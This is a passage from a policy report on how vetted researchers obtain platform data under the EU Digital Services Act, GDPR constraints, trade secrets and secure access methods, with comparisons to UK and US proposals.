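|---|---|---|
| Regulator issues a reasoned request or refuses | 80 working days | 16 |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days | 18 |
| Regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 20 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 21 |
| Regulator and platform agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation ends | Up to 40 working days | 33 |

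The regulator does not have to take part in mediation. If it does, the platform pays all the costs, and the regulator's decision stands unless the two sides agree on something else. The platform can also go to court at any stage. The Irish law firm Matheson advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform which believes the researchers are entitled to nothing may have to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request. A court case could extend the wait well beyond 33 weeks.

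The platform must notify the regulator within three working days of giving access. It must also supply documents that explain the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It may not impose deletion requirements or limit the use of standard analytical software unless the reasoned request allows it.

Researchers may not reuse the data for another project or share them with colleagues outside the application or with a journal's reviewers. If they need more time, they must apply again. The regulator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions. Another team that wanted to check the published results would need its own approval, and by then the company might have deleted the records.

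### The record to December 2026

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, the national coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and common subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission said the coordinators were assessing the applications.

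None had succeeded by 16 September, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk. No report of an approval or a reasoned request had appeared by early December, more than 13 months after the portal opened.

Delay at the platforms cannot explain this, because a platform does not have to act on an application until it receives a reasoned request. Even for an application filed on 19 May, the 80 working days ended around 10 September. By the time of Weller's talk, the coordinators should therefore have refused each of the 49 applications or told the applicants about a delay, unless the applicants had withdrawn. The coordinators do not appear to have published how many applications were refused, delayed or withdrawn, so outsiders cannot tell whether most applicants failed the conditions or are still waiting.

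Weller said the coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. This may let applicants fix mistakes that would otherwise lead to a refusal, but it also takes time. The Commission can fine a platform that ignores a reasoned request, but that power does not help researchers still waiting for a coordinator to issue one.

### The refusal of a request for TikTok data

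*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, gives the fullest public account of an application. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, studies how people make money from commercial and political content. It wanted data on Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks in December 2024, which supported the team's argument that this was a systemic risk.

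The team asked for some public content that it could not reliably get from TikTok's API, including posts with certain hashtags or from specific accounts. It also asked for non-public material: records of posts that people had reshared outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and the internal guidelines TikTok's staff use to enforce its rules. It hoped to use these data to measure the risks from paid political content, see whether creators disclosed payments, and study how TikTok and its users applied the rules.

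The researchers were better prepared than most. Two had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how the procedure should work, and their security plans met standards they had already satisfied to win research grants. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened.

The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. It found that the application failed on five of seven points:

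- proof that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers
- independence from commercial interests
- security and confidentiality
- justification of the data and the time frames
- an explanation of which results the team would publish, given the data protection concerns

The two remaining conditions in Article 40(8) require researchers to disclose their funding and to pursue a purpose connected with systemic risk, so the regulator apparently accepted the research topic.

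The researchers failed the first point, which should have been the easiest because all three worked full time at universities. Their documents were not in one of the Irish regulator's official languages, which Goanta and Iamnitchi call an unfortunate oversight. The researchers had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply because they had filed in the Netherlands, but the Dutch coordinator's assessment was only an opinion, and Irish law governed the whole decision.

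Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the application like a grant proposal, which academics write for other academics. They now see it as a request for a legal decision that someone could challenge in court, so it needs much stronger proof. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Teams from several universities also need contracts that settle, for example, who is liable if data leaks.

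Goanta and Iamnitchi also say that they applied too soon, and that incomplete applications slow down the queue for everyone. But the researchers were not solely responsible for incomplete applications. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish guidance on security, data protection and proportionality on 20 February, the day after the refusal. The portal had opened almost four months before this guidance appeared, which made incomplete applications likely. Irish law also allowed the regulator to ask for translated documents before it decided, but Goanta and Iamnitchi do not mention any such request.

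They conclude that Article 40 will not solve researchers' general shortage of data. They think it suits a few very sensitive projects, some of which may not fit ordinary academic publishing because reviewers cannot see the data. They still call the provision "a great tool and promise" and accept that such data need strict safeguards.

The refusal shows that experienced researchers with a suitable subject could fail on most of the other conditions, but a single case, especially one from the first day, cannot show how the regulator treats applications in general. Some of the faults, such as the language of the documents, would be easy to correct in a new application. Justifying the data requested is harder, because applicants do not know exactly what a platform holds.

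### Justifying data that researchers cannot see

Botero Arcila and colleagues' main criticism is that researchers must explain why they need particular data but know little about what platforms record, because platforms have refused them access before. Global Partners Digital (2026) compares this to a library that makes visitors list every book they need by exact title and author without letting them see the catalogue.

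The comparison is slightly overstated, because the delegated act requires a catalogue and asks applicants to name specific data attributes only "where possible". The Lyon team could ask for a record of each time a video appeared on a girl's screen without knowing what the company calls that record. The dieting labels would be harder to request, because unless the team knows whether they exist and how accurate they are, it cannot say whether it needs them or should label the videos itself.

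Botero Arcila and colleagues also argue that some risks are visible only in data about a whole platform or network. They use political polarisation as an example, since a person's views are extreme only by comparison with other people's. Researchers who request a narrow set of data can therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a network has 1,000 users. On a political scale, 900 of them are at 0, 50 are at −10 and 50 are at +10, so their average distance from the centre is 1 point. If a researcher requests data only on users who posted certain political words, and gets 90 of the extreme users and 10 of the moderate ones, the average distance in the sample is 9 points, and the researcher would overestimate polarisation ninefold.

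This is a good argument against relying on keyword searches, but it doesn't prove that researchers need everyone's data. A random sample of users would give roughly the right average and expose far fewer people. The case for complete data is stronger when a study depends on connections between users, such as a study of how a rumour passes from one group to another, because a random sample of accounts leaves out most of those connections.

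Botero Arcila and colleagues say researchers especially need broad data in Europe. American studies can often place people on a single scale from liberal to conservative. In France, attitudes to elites and to the EU also help explain how people behave online, and researchers may not know in advance which attitudes matter on a given platform. Botero Arcila and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower request may be enough when the risk is well understood.

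They propose that coordinators accept large requests as proportionate when the research requires them, if necessary with extra protection such as a data vault where researchers could look at the types of data before choosing. They also want researchers to be able to change their requests as they learn more. Under the Irish regulator's current rules, researchers who discover halfway through a project that they need another month of data have to file a new application.

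*Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated political messaging, proposes a required minimum instead. Platforms would have to provide certain kinds of data, including data that reveal coordination across a network, regardless of what the platform or the coordinator thought of an individual request. This would spare researchers some guesswork, but a coordinator would still have to decide how much of the data each project needed.

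### What the catalogues contain

Article 6(4) of the final delegated act requires platforms to provide a data catalogue, which is supposed to reduce guesswork for researchers. Botero Arcila and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the act dropped a draft requirement for platforms to provide an overview of their data. But a catalogue that may leave things out is much less useful than a full inventory, and Weller considers the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial.

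In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) examined the catalogues that platforms began publishing in November 2025. Meta and Google mainly linked to existing datasets and APIs, so an applicant would learn little about the companies' internal records. TikTok, Amazon and Temu published tables of mostly numerical measures. The shopping site Zalando listed the widest range of records, including A/B tests and moderation documents. Its catalogue suggests that a company can describe such records publicly without revealing their contents.

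Platforms can also edit their catalogues at any time without publishing a list of changes, so GESIS, a German social science institute, began taking regular copies. Its *Data Catalogue Monitor* had recorded 655 changes across 25 platforms by 19 August 2026 and classed 45 of them as significant. An applicant would be wise to save a copy too, in case a dataset disappears from the catalogue while the coordinator is considering the request.

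Annabell points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". During the consultation on the delegated act in late 2024, Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should cover only raw numerical datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data for researchers, for example by adding new logging software.

If Booking.com and Amazon were right, Goanta and Iamnitchi's team could not have obtained TikTok's internal moderation guidelines, because these are text. The companies' interpretation is hard to reconcile with the delegated act, whose examples include changelogs and archives of moderated content. Annabell warns that a narrow interpretation would particularly harm qualitative research in the humanities and social sciences, which often depends on documents and other non-numerical material.

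Meta's better argument is that the DSA lets a platform ask for a data request to be amended when it does not have the data. The delegated act gives the non-existence of data as an example of a valid reason. A company that never recorded how long a video stayed on screen probably does not have to start. But calculating a total from existing logs does not require collecting anything new. If platforms could refuse to calculate totals, researchers who need only a total might have to request individual records, which would be worse for users' privacy.

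### The case for strict vetting

Regulators have good reason to be careful, because a person's full viewing history can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, and the people in a random sample will not have agreed to take part. The Lyon team's request would cover thousands of children. If a vetted researcher leaked such data, the victims could not undo the harm, and coordinators would probably find it harder to approve later projects.

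Another reason is legal risk, because platforms can challenge a reasoned request in court and the first cases may influence how regulators handle later ones. A coordinator that approved a poorly documented application could lose to a well-funded company and leave other researchers worse off. The law firm Matheson expects case law to develop quickly. It also notes that the Irish regulator has a lot to judge, including the platform's confidentiality claims, whether a project really concerns a systemic risk, and how the DSA fits with copyright and data protection law.

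Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* questions whether the act gives the coordinators who vet applications enough means to reject those that raise concerns. A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, argues that the proportionality requirement is a better way to balance research against privacy and other interests than debating definitions such as "publicly accessible".

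These arguments justify close checks on security, independence and the amount of data, but not refusing a full-time academic over the language of an employment document when the regulator could have asked for a translation. Strict vetting also means losing some research. If a request about one election isn't approved until after the next, the results will come too late for regulators to use.

Researchers disagree about what the slow start means. In *Moving Targets, Moving Politics*, de Vreese and Tromble (2026) argue that friction is a sign that regulation is beginning to matter, because companies that have long controlled access to their data can be expected to resist a law that takes some of that control away. They list unclear procedures, inconsistent timelines, under-resourced regulators and evasive platforms among the early problems, but want governments and researchers to keep enforcing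 and improving the present system instead of redesigning it. Their greatest fear is that people will tire of it and give up. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* is much gloomier, saying that only the hope of a later recovery sustains the system.

Ohme and Seiling's view is closer to de Vreese and Tromble's. They acknowledge uneven compliance, uncertain technical standards and scarce funding, but call the DSA a turning point because research no longer depends on a company's goodwill. This is correct as a description of the law, since a platform that defies a reasoned request risks a fine, whereas Facebook could delay the Social Science One data without legal penalty.

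De Vreese and Tromble's explanation fits the route to public data better than this one. X and Meta obstructed researchers there, and the Commission took action against both. On the non-public route, the known delays and the one documented refusal came from public authorities, before any platform had received a reasoned request. Platforms may have contributed by publishing thin catalogues, but their resistance cannot be the main reason an application failed for lack of proof of employment. De Vreese and Tromble are right that a first year without approvals does not prove that the law has failed, since regulators and universities are still learning a new procedure, but it does not show that the law is working either. The remedies they favour would have to include more staff and clearer guidance at the coordinators as well as pressure on the companies.

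## Privacy, trade secrets and secure environments

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people for researchers to use. AOL had replaced each name with a number, but within days reporters from The New York Times identified user 4417749, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

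Exposure data have the same weakness. Suppose an app has 10 million users, each video reaches one user in 1,000, and people choose videos independently of one another. If a woman's former husband knows three videos that she watched, the expected number of other users who watched all three is

10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000)³ = 0.01

so he can almost certainly pick out her record and read the rest of it. Real viewing habits overlap, so he might need to know more than three videos, but removing her name would not protect her.

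Each copy of the data adds to the risk of a leak. If 100 research projects each hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Tech Policy Press points out that some of the data may go to universities in countries with weaker data protection than the EU's. A government there might also demand the data from the university. The data could also help spammers evade a platform's defences. If there were a leak, the platform would probably get much of the blame.

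This is a strong argument against giving many researchers their own copies of the data, but a much weaker one against letting them analyse it without being able to take it away.

### The Cambridge Analytica affair

Companies more often cite Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, set up a private company and in 2014 agreed to supply data to SCL, the consultancy's parent group. His app paid Facebook users a small sum to take a personality survey. About 270,000 people used the app and gave it access to their profiles.

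At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, such as their birthdays, locations and the pages they had liked, unless the friends had changed their settings. Facebook later estimated that the app might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's company used the survey answers to work out how to predict personality from page likes, predicted the friends' personalities, and matched the results to American voter records. It gave SCL the personality scores, names and other profile details. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the app had told users it would not download identifying information, although it collected their Facebook user numbers.

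Facebook's rules forbade Kogan from selling the data or passing it on. When The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. It did not notify the people affected until 2018, after a former employee of the consultancy spoke to the press.

Kogan got the data through an interface that Facebook offered to ordinary app developers, not through a research programme. A Cambridge ethics committee later refused his request to use the data for academic work. A commercial contract like his should also disqualify an applicant under the DSA. The affair is therefore poor evidence that vetted research access is dangerous. But it shows that a university post does not guarantee good conduct, that one person's consent cannot cover their friends, and that a company has little control over data once someone else has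 a copy. A regulator that accepts a researcher's claim to be independent without checking it could make a mistake similar to Facebook's.

The Cambridge Analytica affair is also weak evidence about how such data can affect an election. The UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used common analytical methods and had probably exaggerated how much data it held.

### Legal bases for sharing and receiving data

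The GDPR requires both the platform that discloses personal data and the researcher who receives them to have a legal basis. For non-public data, the European Commission's delegated act states that Article 40(4) of the DSA creates a legal obligation to share whatever the reasoned request specifies. That obligation is the platform's legal basis, so the platform does not need its users' consent.

Researchers need their own legal basis, which for vetted researchers is either a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. A task in the public interest requires a law that authorises the research. *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) cites a provision of the French Research Code as an example, and the Lyon team described earlier might use it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection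 authorities, issued these guidelines in April as a draft for consultation.

A private institute not covered by such a law can try to rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which explain this legal basis, set three conditions: the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; there must be no equally effective method that is less intrusive; and the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh it. The draft on research lets scientists give their work significant weight when assessing the third condition.

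The GDPR also presumes that research is compatible with whatever purpose a company collected the data for. A video app that collected viewing histories to recommend videos does not have to show that a study of teenagers' health is a related purpose.

### Sensitive data and the duty to inform users

The rules are stricter for data about health, political opinions, sexuality and similar matters, and for data that could reveal them. A viewing history full of dieting videos might count as health data, for example. The delegated act points vetted researchers to two exceptions, one for substantial public interest and one for scientific research. Both depend on EU or national law, so two equally careful teams in different countries may not have the same chance of using them.

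Researchers who collect public posts can also rely on an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The EDPB sets a high threshold for this. A politician's public statements of opinion meet it, and a user's own post about an illness may too, if the platform makes posts public only when the user chooses that setting. A photograph that reveals a friend's illness does not, because the friend did not post it. A researcher who scrapes a million posts cannot easily check each one against this threshold.

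Researchers must also use anonymous data where that is enough for the study, and otherwise replace names with pseudonyms. The Lyon team could count dieting videos from anonymous totals. To learn whether the same girls kept seeing them, it would need each girl's data to carry the same number for six months, and her viewing history might then identify her. In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou describes another draft from the Board under which the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to have of identifying people. A team in a locked environment might benefit from that approach, but not if the viewing histories themselves identify people.

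People normally have a right to know who is using their data. A researcher who receives data from a platform must tell them, unless this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously damage the research. Even then, the researcher should publish a general notice. The Lyon team would have no contact details, but the app could send the girls a message on the team's behalf, as the EDPB recommends in similar cases.

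Warning the girls in advance could change what they watch, so there is good reason to delay the warning in a study of future viewing. That reason doesn't apply to a study of old logs, because the viewing has already happened. There, the risk is that the girls who object to the study differ from the rest, which would cause the same bias as selective data donation. The draft guidelines allow researchers to reject objections when the work is necessary for a public-interest task.

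Meeting these requirements takes time and legal help. The Center for User Rights, a German project, advises applicants to attach a diagram of data flows when many organisations or systems are involved. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the platforms' large legal teams with the small, fragmented ones at universities. A standard set of documents for common kinds of study would reduce the universities' disadvantage without weakening protection.

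### What the Data Protection Board's DSA guidelines leave open

TikTok has asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the DSA with the GDPR. The final version (2.0) of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September 2026, has no section on Article 40 of the DSA. People who commented on the 2025 draft had pointed out the gap, and the EDPB (2026) replied in its consultation report that it would deal with the subject separately, but gave no date.

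The guidelines therefore don't settle any questions specific to researchers, but some of their general positions are relevant. The Board treats the DSA and the GDPR as laws of equal rank that authorities must interpret consistently. Wünschelbaum similarly argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that the GDPR remains the framework for balancing data protection against other rights, and that laws such as the DSA can shape how its open terms are interpreted. On this view, neither a platform nor a researcher can settle a dispute just by citing the law they prefer.

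Version 2.0 made several changes to the 2025 draft:

| Subject | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Advertising labels | Names legal obligation as the most suitable basis for processing data to comply with the DSA's duty |
| Recommendations | Accepts that not all recommender systems pose risks; users who choose a feed without profiling should not be profiled for recommendations while they use it |
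| Voluntary searches for illegal content | Accepts that these often require personal data and clarifies the legal basis |
| People who report content | Adds that platforms may need to identify them to prevent misuse |
| Manipulative design | Narrows an example to designs that trick people into giving up more data |
| Minors | Accepts that a law other than the DSA may justify storing a user's age |

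The first change supports the delegated act's reasoning because it treats another DSA duty as a legal obligation under the GDPR. The second may make some research harder. If a platform stops profiling people who turn personalisation off, researchers will have less data for comparing them with everyone else.

The largest gap concerns public data, which the delegated act does not cover. Article 40(12) is also a legal duty, so a platform should be able to rely on it in the same way. TikTok's request for guidance is reasonable for public data, but the delegated act has largely answered it for non-public data.

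### Ranking weights, spam signals and trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a platform objects that a reasoned request would endanger its trade secrets or its security, the national coordinator must consider whether the platform has supported its claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the terms of access already prevent it.

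| Information | Possible harm from disclosure | A safer substitute | What the study would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Rivals copy them; marketers tailor posts to them | Measured effects of changing a weight | The ability to reconstruct a post's score |
| Spam signals | Spammers stay just under the limits | A list of accounts the filter caught, without reasons | An explanation of the filter's mistakes |
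| Advertising prices | Rivals learn what customers pay | Weekly averages by type of advertiser | Analysis of single campaigns |
| Tests of unreleased features | Rivals learn the company's plans | Results after the launch | The chance to warn users beforehand |

The case for secrecy is strongest for spam signals. If a filter blocks accounts that send more than 50 links an hour, a spammer who learns the limit will stay below it. The case for hiding ranking weights is weaker, because marketers can already learn roughly what a feed promotes by trial and error, and X has published its weights. Publication could still cause harm, but a company that predicts serious damage should have to explain why its service differs from X's.

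Redacted data can be enough to study what a system did, but not why it did it. A team can measure how often a spam filter blocks genuine activists by reviewing a sample of blocked accounts and judging each one itself. To find out whether the filter penalises people who post in two languages, the team may also need to see the signals the filter uses. A confidentiality agreement could allow this and let the team publish its finding without the exact limits, although readers could not then check that part of the work.

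Platforms might also use confidentiality terms to control criticism. Pierri and colleagues report that, in meetings about the DSA, some companies alluded to possible legal action against researchers and non-profit groups. Under the delegated act, the coordinator considers any proposed non-disclosure agreement when setting the terms of access, so a company should not be able to later add a broad ban on discussing its systems.

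The EU has accepted a larger commercial risk under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law that requires Google's parent company to share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the European Data Protection Board called the click data highly unique but accepted anonymisation backed by contract. If direct competitors can receive such data, it is hard to argue that independent scientists never should. But Talus (2026), who chairs the Board, told the Commission that the safeguards might not be sufficient in other circumstances, so they cannot be assumed to suffice for research.

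### Four ways to deliver the data

The national coordinator chooses how a vetted researcher gets access to non-public data, and the platform's suggestions are not binding. The table compares the main options.

| Method | Privacy risk | Possible analyses | Main cost | Who can watch the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | Highest, because a copy leaves the platform | Almost any, including links to other data | Secure storage at the university | The university |
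| API | High if researchers can keep the results | Whatever the fields and quotas allow | Building and maintaining the interface | The company can log every request |
| Secure environment | Lower, because the data stay inside | Most, if it has suitable software and accepts outside data | Computers and staff to check exports | Whoever operates it |
| Researcher's code on the company's machines | Lowest, if only totals come out | Questions fixed in advance | Staff to run the code and check results | The company sees the code and the results |

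Suppose the Lyon team also had survey answers about eating disorders from girls who had agreed to take part. If the company gave it a file of the girls' viewing histories, the team could join the two datasets on its own computers, but a thief could steal both. A secure environment that let the team bring in the survey would reduce that risk, but Meta's does not allow this. If the team could only send code to the company, it could calculate how often girls with symptoms saw dieting videos, but it could not watch a sample of the videos to check the company's labels.

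No secure environment is perfectly safe, since a researcher can still photograph the screen. Someone also has to check that the results do not reveal individuals. A table showing that one girl in a village watched 400 dieting videos would identify her even without her name. Operators can suppress small groups or add noise, as differential privacy does, but both methods make rare events harder to study.

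When a coordinator requires a secure environment, the European Commission's delegated act obliges the environment's operator to give each researcher an individual login, limit access to the approved data, keep logs for audits and provide enough computing power. The platform or a third party can be the operator. The act does not specify who may read the logs. A platform that could read them might learn what a critical study was finding months before publication, and prepare its defence or change its feed. An independent operator that showed the logs only to auditors would avoid this, and seems the best choice for individual viewing histories. For weekly totals, a secure environment would be an unnecessary expense.

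Running code on the company's machines protects users well but makes errors hard to find. The error in Facebook's URLs dataset lasted about two years partly because researchers saw only totals. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, some platforms suggested going further and having researchers state hypotheses for the company to test. Researchers would then control neither the data nor the calculation, which would defeat much of the purpose of independent access.

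### Deletion and repeatable research

A study is weaker evidence if nobody can repeat it, but keeping the data for a second team prolongs the risk to the people the data describe. The GDPR allows researchers to keep some data after a project ends. The EDPB considers storage typically justified for as long as others need the data to verify the results, for example in peer review. Researchers must set the storage period, or at least the criteria for it, in advance. They may also keep data for later studies in a stated area, but not for unspecified future research.

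People can ask researchers to erase their data. Researchers may refuse only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and only if suitable safeguards are in place. In a sample of 2,000 girls, removing one girl's data changes any percentage by at most about 0.05 points, so the Lyon team could hardly justify refusing a single request. It would have a better case if hundreds of the most heavily exposed girls asked for erasure.

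Many companies' deletion rules for public data are stricter than this. TikTok's API terms require researchers to delete any post that has disappeared from the service, even if its author hasn't asked them to and the loss damages the study. In Bekavac and Mayer's audit, political posts disappeared faster than others, so a team that deleted posts as required would gradually change its own results. The delegated act limits such rules for non-public data, but every reasoned request sets an end date for access, and a journal may ask for new calculations after that date.

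A frozen copy in a secure environment would reduce the conflict. The original team could lose access on the agreed date, while the environment's operator kept the data for a fixed period so that another approved team could rerun the analysis. The EDPB accepts in its draft that an organisation supplying anonymised data may keep the identifiable version so that others can reproduce the results. It would be better if someone other than the platform held the copy, since a platform with the only copy would control the evidence against itself. The operator would still have to handle erasure requests, and could record how many people it had removed so that a second team knew why its totals differed.

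A pending change to the GDPR may affect who can use the research exemptions. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026 ahead of negotiations between the EU's legislators, Science Europe asks the legislators to include reproducibility research explicitly. Otherwise, a team that only wanted to check someone else's platform study might find it harder to justify keeping the data.

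## Laws and proposals outside the EU

The access rights in the EU's DSA seldom help researchers who study British or American users. The UK has passed a law that lets ministers create a comparable right, but they have not done so. In the United States, senators have introduced an access bill in three successive Congresses, but it has not passed, and the federal government now attacks the DSA as censorship.

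### The UK's power to create access by regulation

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services in the UK to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, but it gave researchers no right to the services' data. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recommended a broad power to write access rules after Ofcom, the communications regulator, had reported on researcher access. Parliament granted this power in section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which has been fully in force since 20 August 2025.

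The section allows, but does not require, the Secretary of State to make regulations obliging services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The regulations can set out who may apply, on what grounds, with what safeguards and for what fee. They can also put Ofcom, another organisation or a new body in charge.

The power applies to any service that the Online Safety Act regulates, so the rules could cover small forums that the DSA leaves out. Research counts as independent unless it is done on behalf of a regulated service, so work by journalists and campaign groups could qualify. Ministers can narrow the range of services covered or the kinds of research that qualify.

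Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published on a technology trade association's blog, calls the scope of "online safety matters" potentially very broad. Companies can fairly complain that they cannot estimate the cost of a duty that is still undefined. But before making regulations, the minister must consult them, researchers, Ofcom and the data protection regulator. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve the first set of regulations.

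The regulations can include fines, audits, powers to enter premises and criminal offences. They cannot require a company to break data protection law, but any assessment of whether they do must take the new duty into account. A company could therefore probably treat the duty as its legal basis for sharing personal data. The Commission's delegated act does much the same for platforms in the EU.

### Ofcom's options and the Taskforce's plan

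Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, published in July 2025, gives the government three options. The mildest is to issue guidance on what the law already permits, for example in scraping and data donation. The second would require companies to set up standard procedures for accrediting researchers and supplying data, and a regulator would step in if they failed. This resembles the EU's route to public data, where enforcement has been slow.

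The third option is an independent intermediary, which could work in several ways. Suppose a team in Leeds wants to compare the ages that three platforms estimated for their users before and after the UK bans social media companies from serving under-16s. The government announced on 15 June 2026 that it would introduce this ban, according to DSIT.

- With a direct access intermediary, the platforms would keep the data and the intermediary would run the interface through which researchers request it. The team might find that the interface did not offer age estimates.
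- With a notice to service intermediary, the team would apply for the age estimates specifically. If the intermediary approved, the platforms would have to provide them.
- With a repository intermediary, the intermediary could hold the data itself. The team could then compare all three platforms in one place.

The notice model is close to the EU's procedure for non-public data, which has no reported approvals yet. A repository would save time on data that many teams want, because platforms would not have to answer each team separately, but a leak could expose users of several services at once. Ofcom thinks no single model will meet every need and suggests combining them. It also warns that schemes with high barriers to entry could exclude smaller organisations. High application fees, which the Act allows, would be one such barrier.

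Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded research programme, set up an expert group, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, in 2025 to develop these ideas. The group's interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (June 2026), found that researchers still lacked access even though the legal position had improved. The final report followed on 9 September. According to Gardener's summary, *Final report* (2026), it recommends clearer guidance on scraping in the public interest, a more standardised form of data donation, and a statutory intermediary to handle accreditation and secure access. The Taskforce also wants platforms to keep offering APIs, especially for research that needs real-time data.

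Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says these routes would develop at different speeds. Guidance on scraping could come first. A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who meet set conditions, could come later. It would probably need a new Act, since the 2025 power only lets ministers make companies provide information. Data donation would start with clearer procedures. It might eventually use the UK's Smart Data framework, a set of rules for moving customers' data between companies, to send a volunteer's records to researchers continuously. Continuous transfers would help where downloadable histories cover only a few days, as on Instagram.

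Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* lists David Zendle as one of the group's core members. He directs a data donation service that the same programme runs, so the group had some interest in promoting donation, although the technical problems it wants to fix are real.

The government has moved slowly. In a written answer of 30 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the department had not yet published a consultation and was still designing a framework with Ofcom, researchers and companies. In September, Boutopoulou wrote that an intermediary's governance, funding and technical design were still undecided. No draft regulations appear to have reached Parliament by early December. If the ban on under-16s takes effect before researchers gain access, they may have no platform data from before the ban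 for comparison.

### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

The main American proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, and colleagues released a draft in December 2021 and introduced the bill a year later (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce legislation to provide public with transparency*, 2022). According to a summary from his office, the early version would have given only university researchers access to platform data.

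Perrino (2023) reports in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* that Coons offered PATA in May 2023 as an amendment to the STOP CSAM Act, a bill against child sexual abuse material, but withdrew it. The following month, he and five co-sponsors reintroduced PATA without its harshest penalty. Under that penalty, a platform that defied an approved request would have lost the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

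That bill also failed to pass. Coons and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced the current bill, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on 1 December 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. PRIA's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, an unofficial summary, lists a second Republican co-sponsor and no votes on the bill. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

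The current bill keeps the main features of the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), which describes the procedure in detail. It would apply to services with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States whose main functions are letting users interact with one another's content and showing them advertisements. It would therefore exclude search engines and most online shops, although the DSA covers the largest of both.

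If a team at a university in Ohio wanted the same records of dieting videos as the Lyon team, its application would need approval from an ethics board, unless the study was exempt. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, would judge the project's scientific merit and decide which data the researchers needed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would assess the privacy and security risks and set safeguards, which could include encryption, a secure environment and a log of the researchers' keystrokes.

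The team could request only data that were necessary, proportionate, unavailable elsewhere and feasible for the platform to provide without undue burden. It could not request private messages, biometric data or precise locations. The platform could appeal to the two agencies if it could not provide the data, if access would seriously weaken security or privacy, or if the safeguards were inadequate. Neither side could ask a court to review the agencies' decision on whether to approve the project.

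In some ways this would suit researchers better than the DSA. They would not have to tie their work to a systemic risk. A group could apply for a series of projects together. The FTC could order a team to delete its data afterwards, but would have to let the team keep enough for others to repeat the study with the agencies' approval. If a platform withheld data, the researchers or their university could sue for an order to release it, whereas in the EU it is unsettled whether researchers can enforce the DSA in court.

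The FTC could treat a platform's refusal as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which can bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Researchers who violated the safeguards, even through negligence, could face civil or criminal action under existing laws. Platforms that followed the rules could not be sued merely for releasing the data.

The bill's weak point is its dependence on federal agencies. In April 2025 the NSF said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict Americans' speech, and it cancelled many existing grants. The 2023 text forbids the agencies to reject applicants because of their political affiliation, but not because of their topic. The FTC would also check every paper for personal information and trade secrets before publication. The text sets no deadline for this review, so an administration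 that disliked a study could delay it without openly refusing it.

### Public disclosure and protection for scrapers

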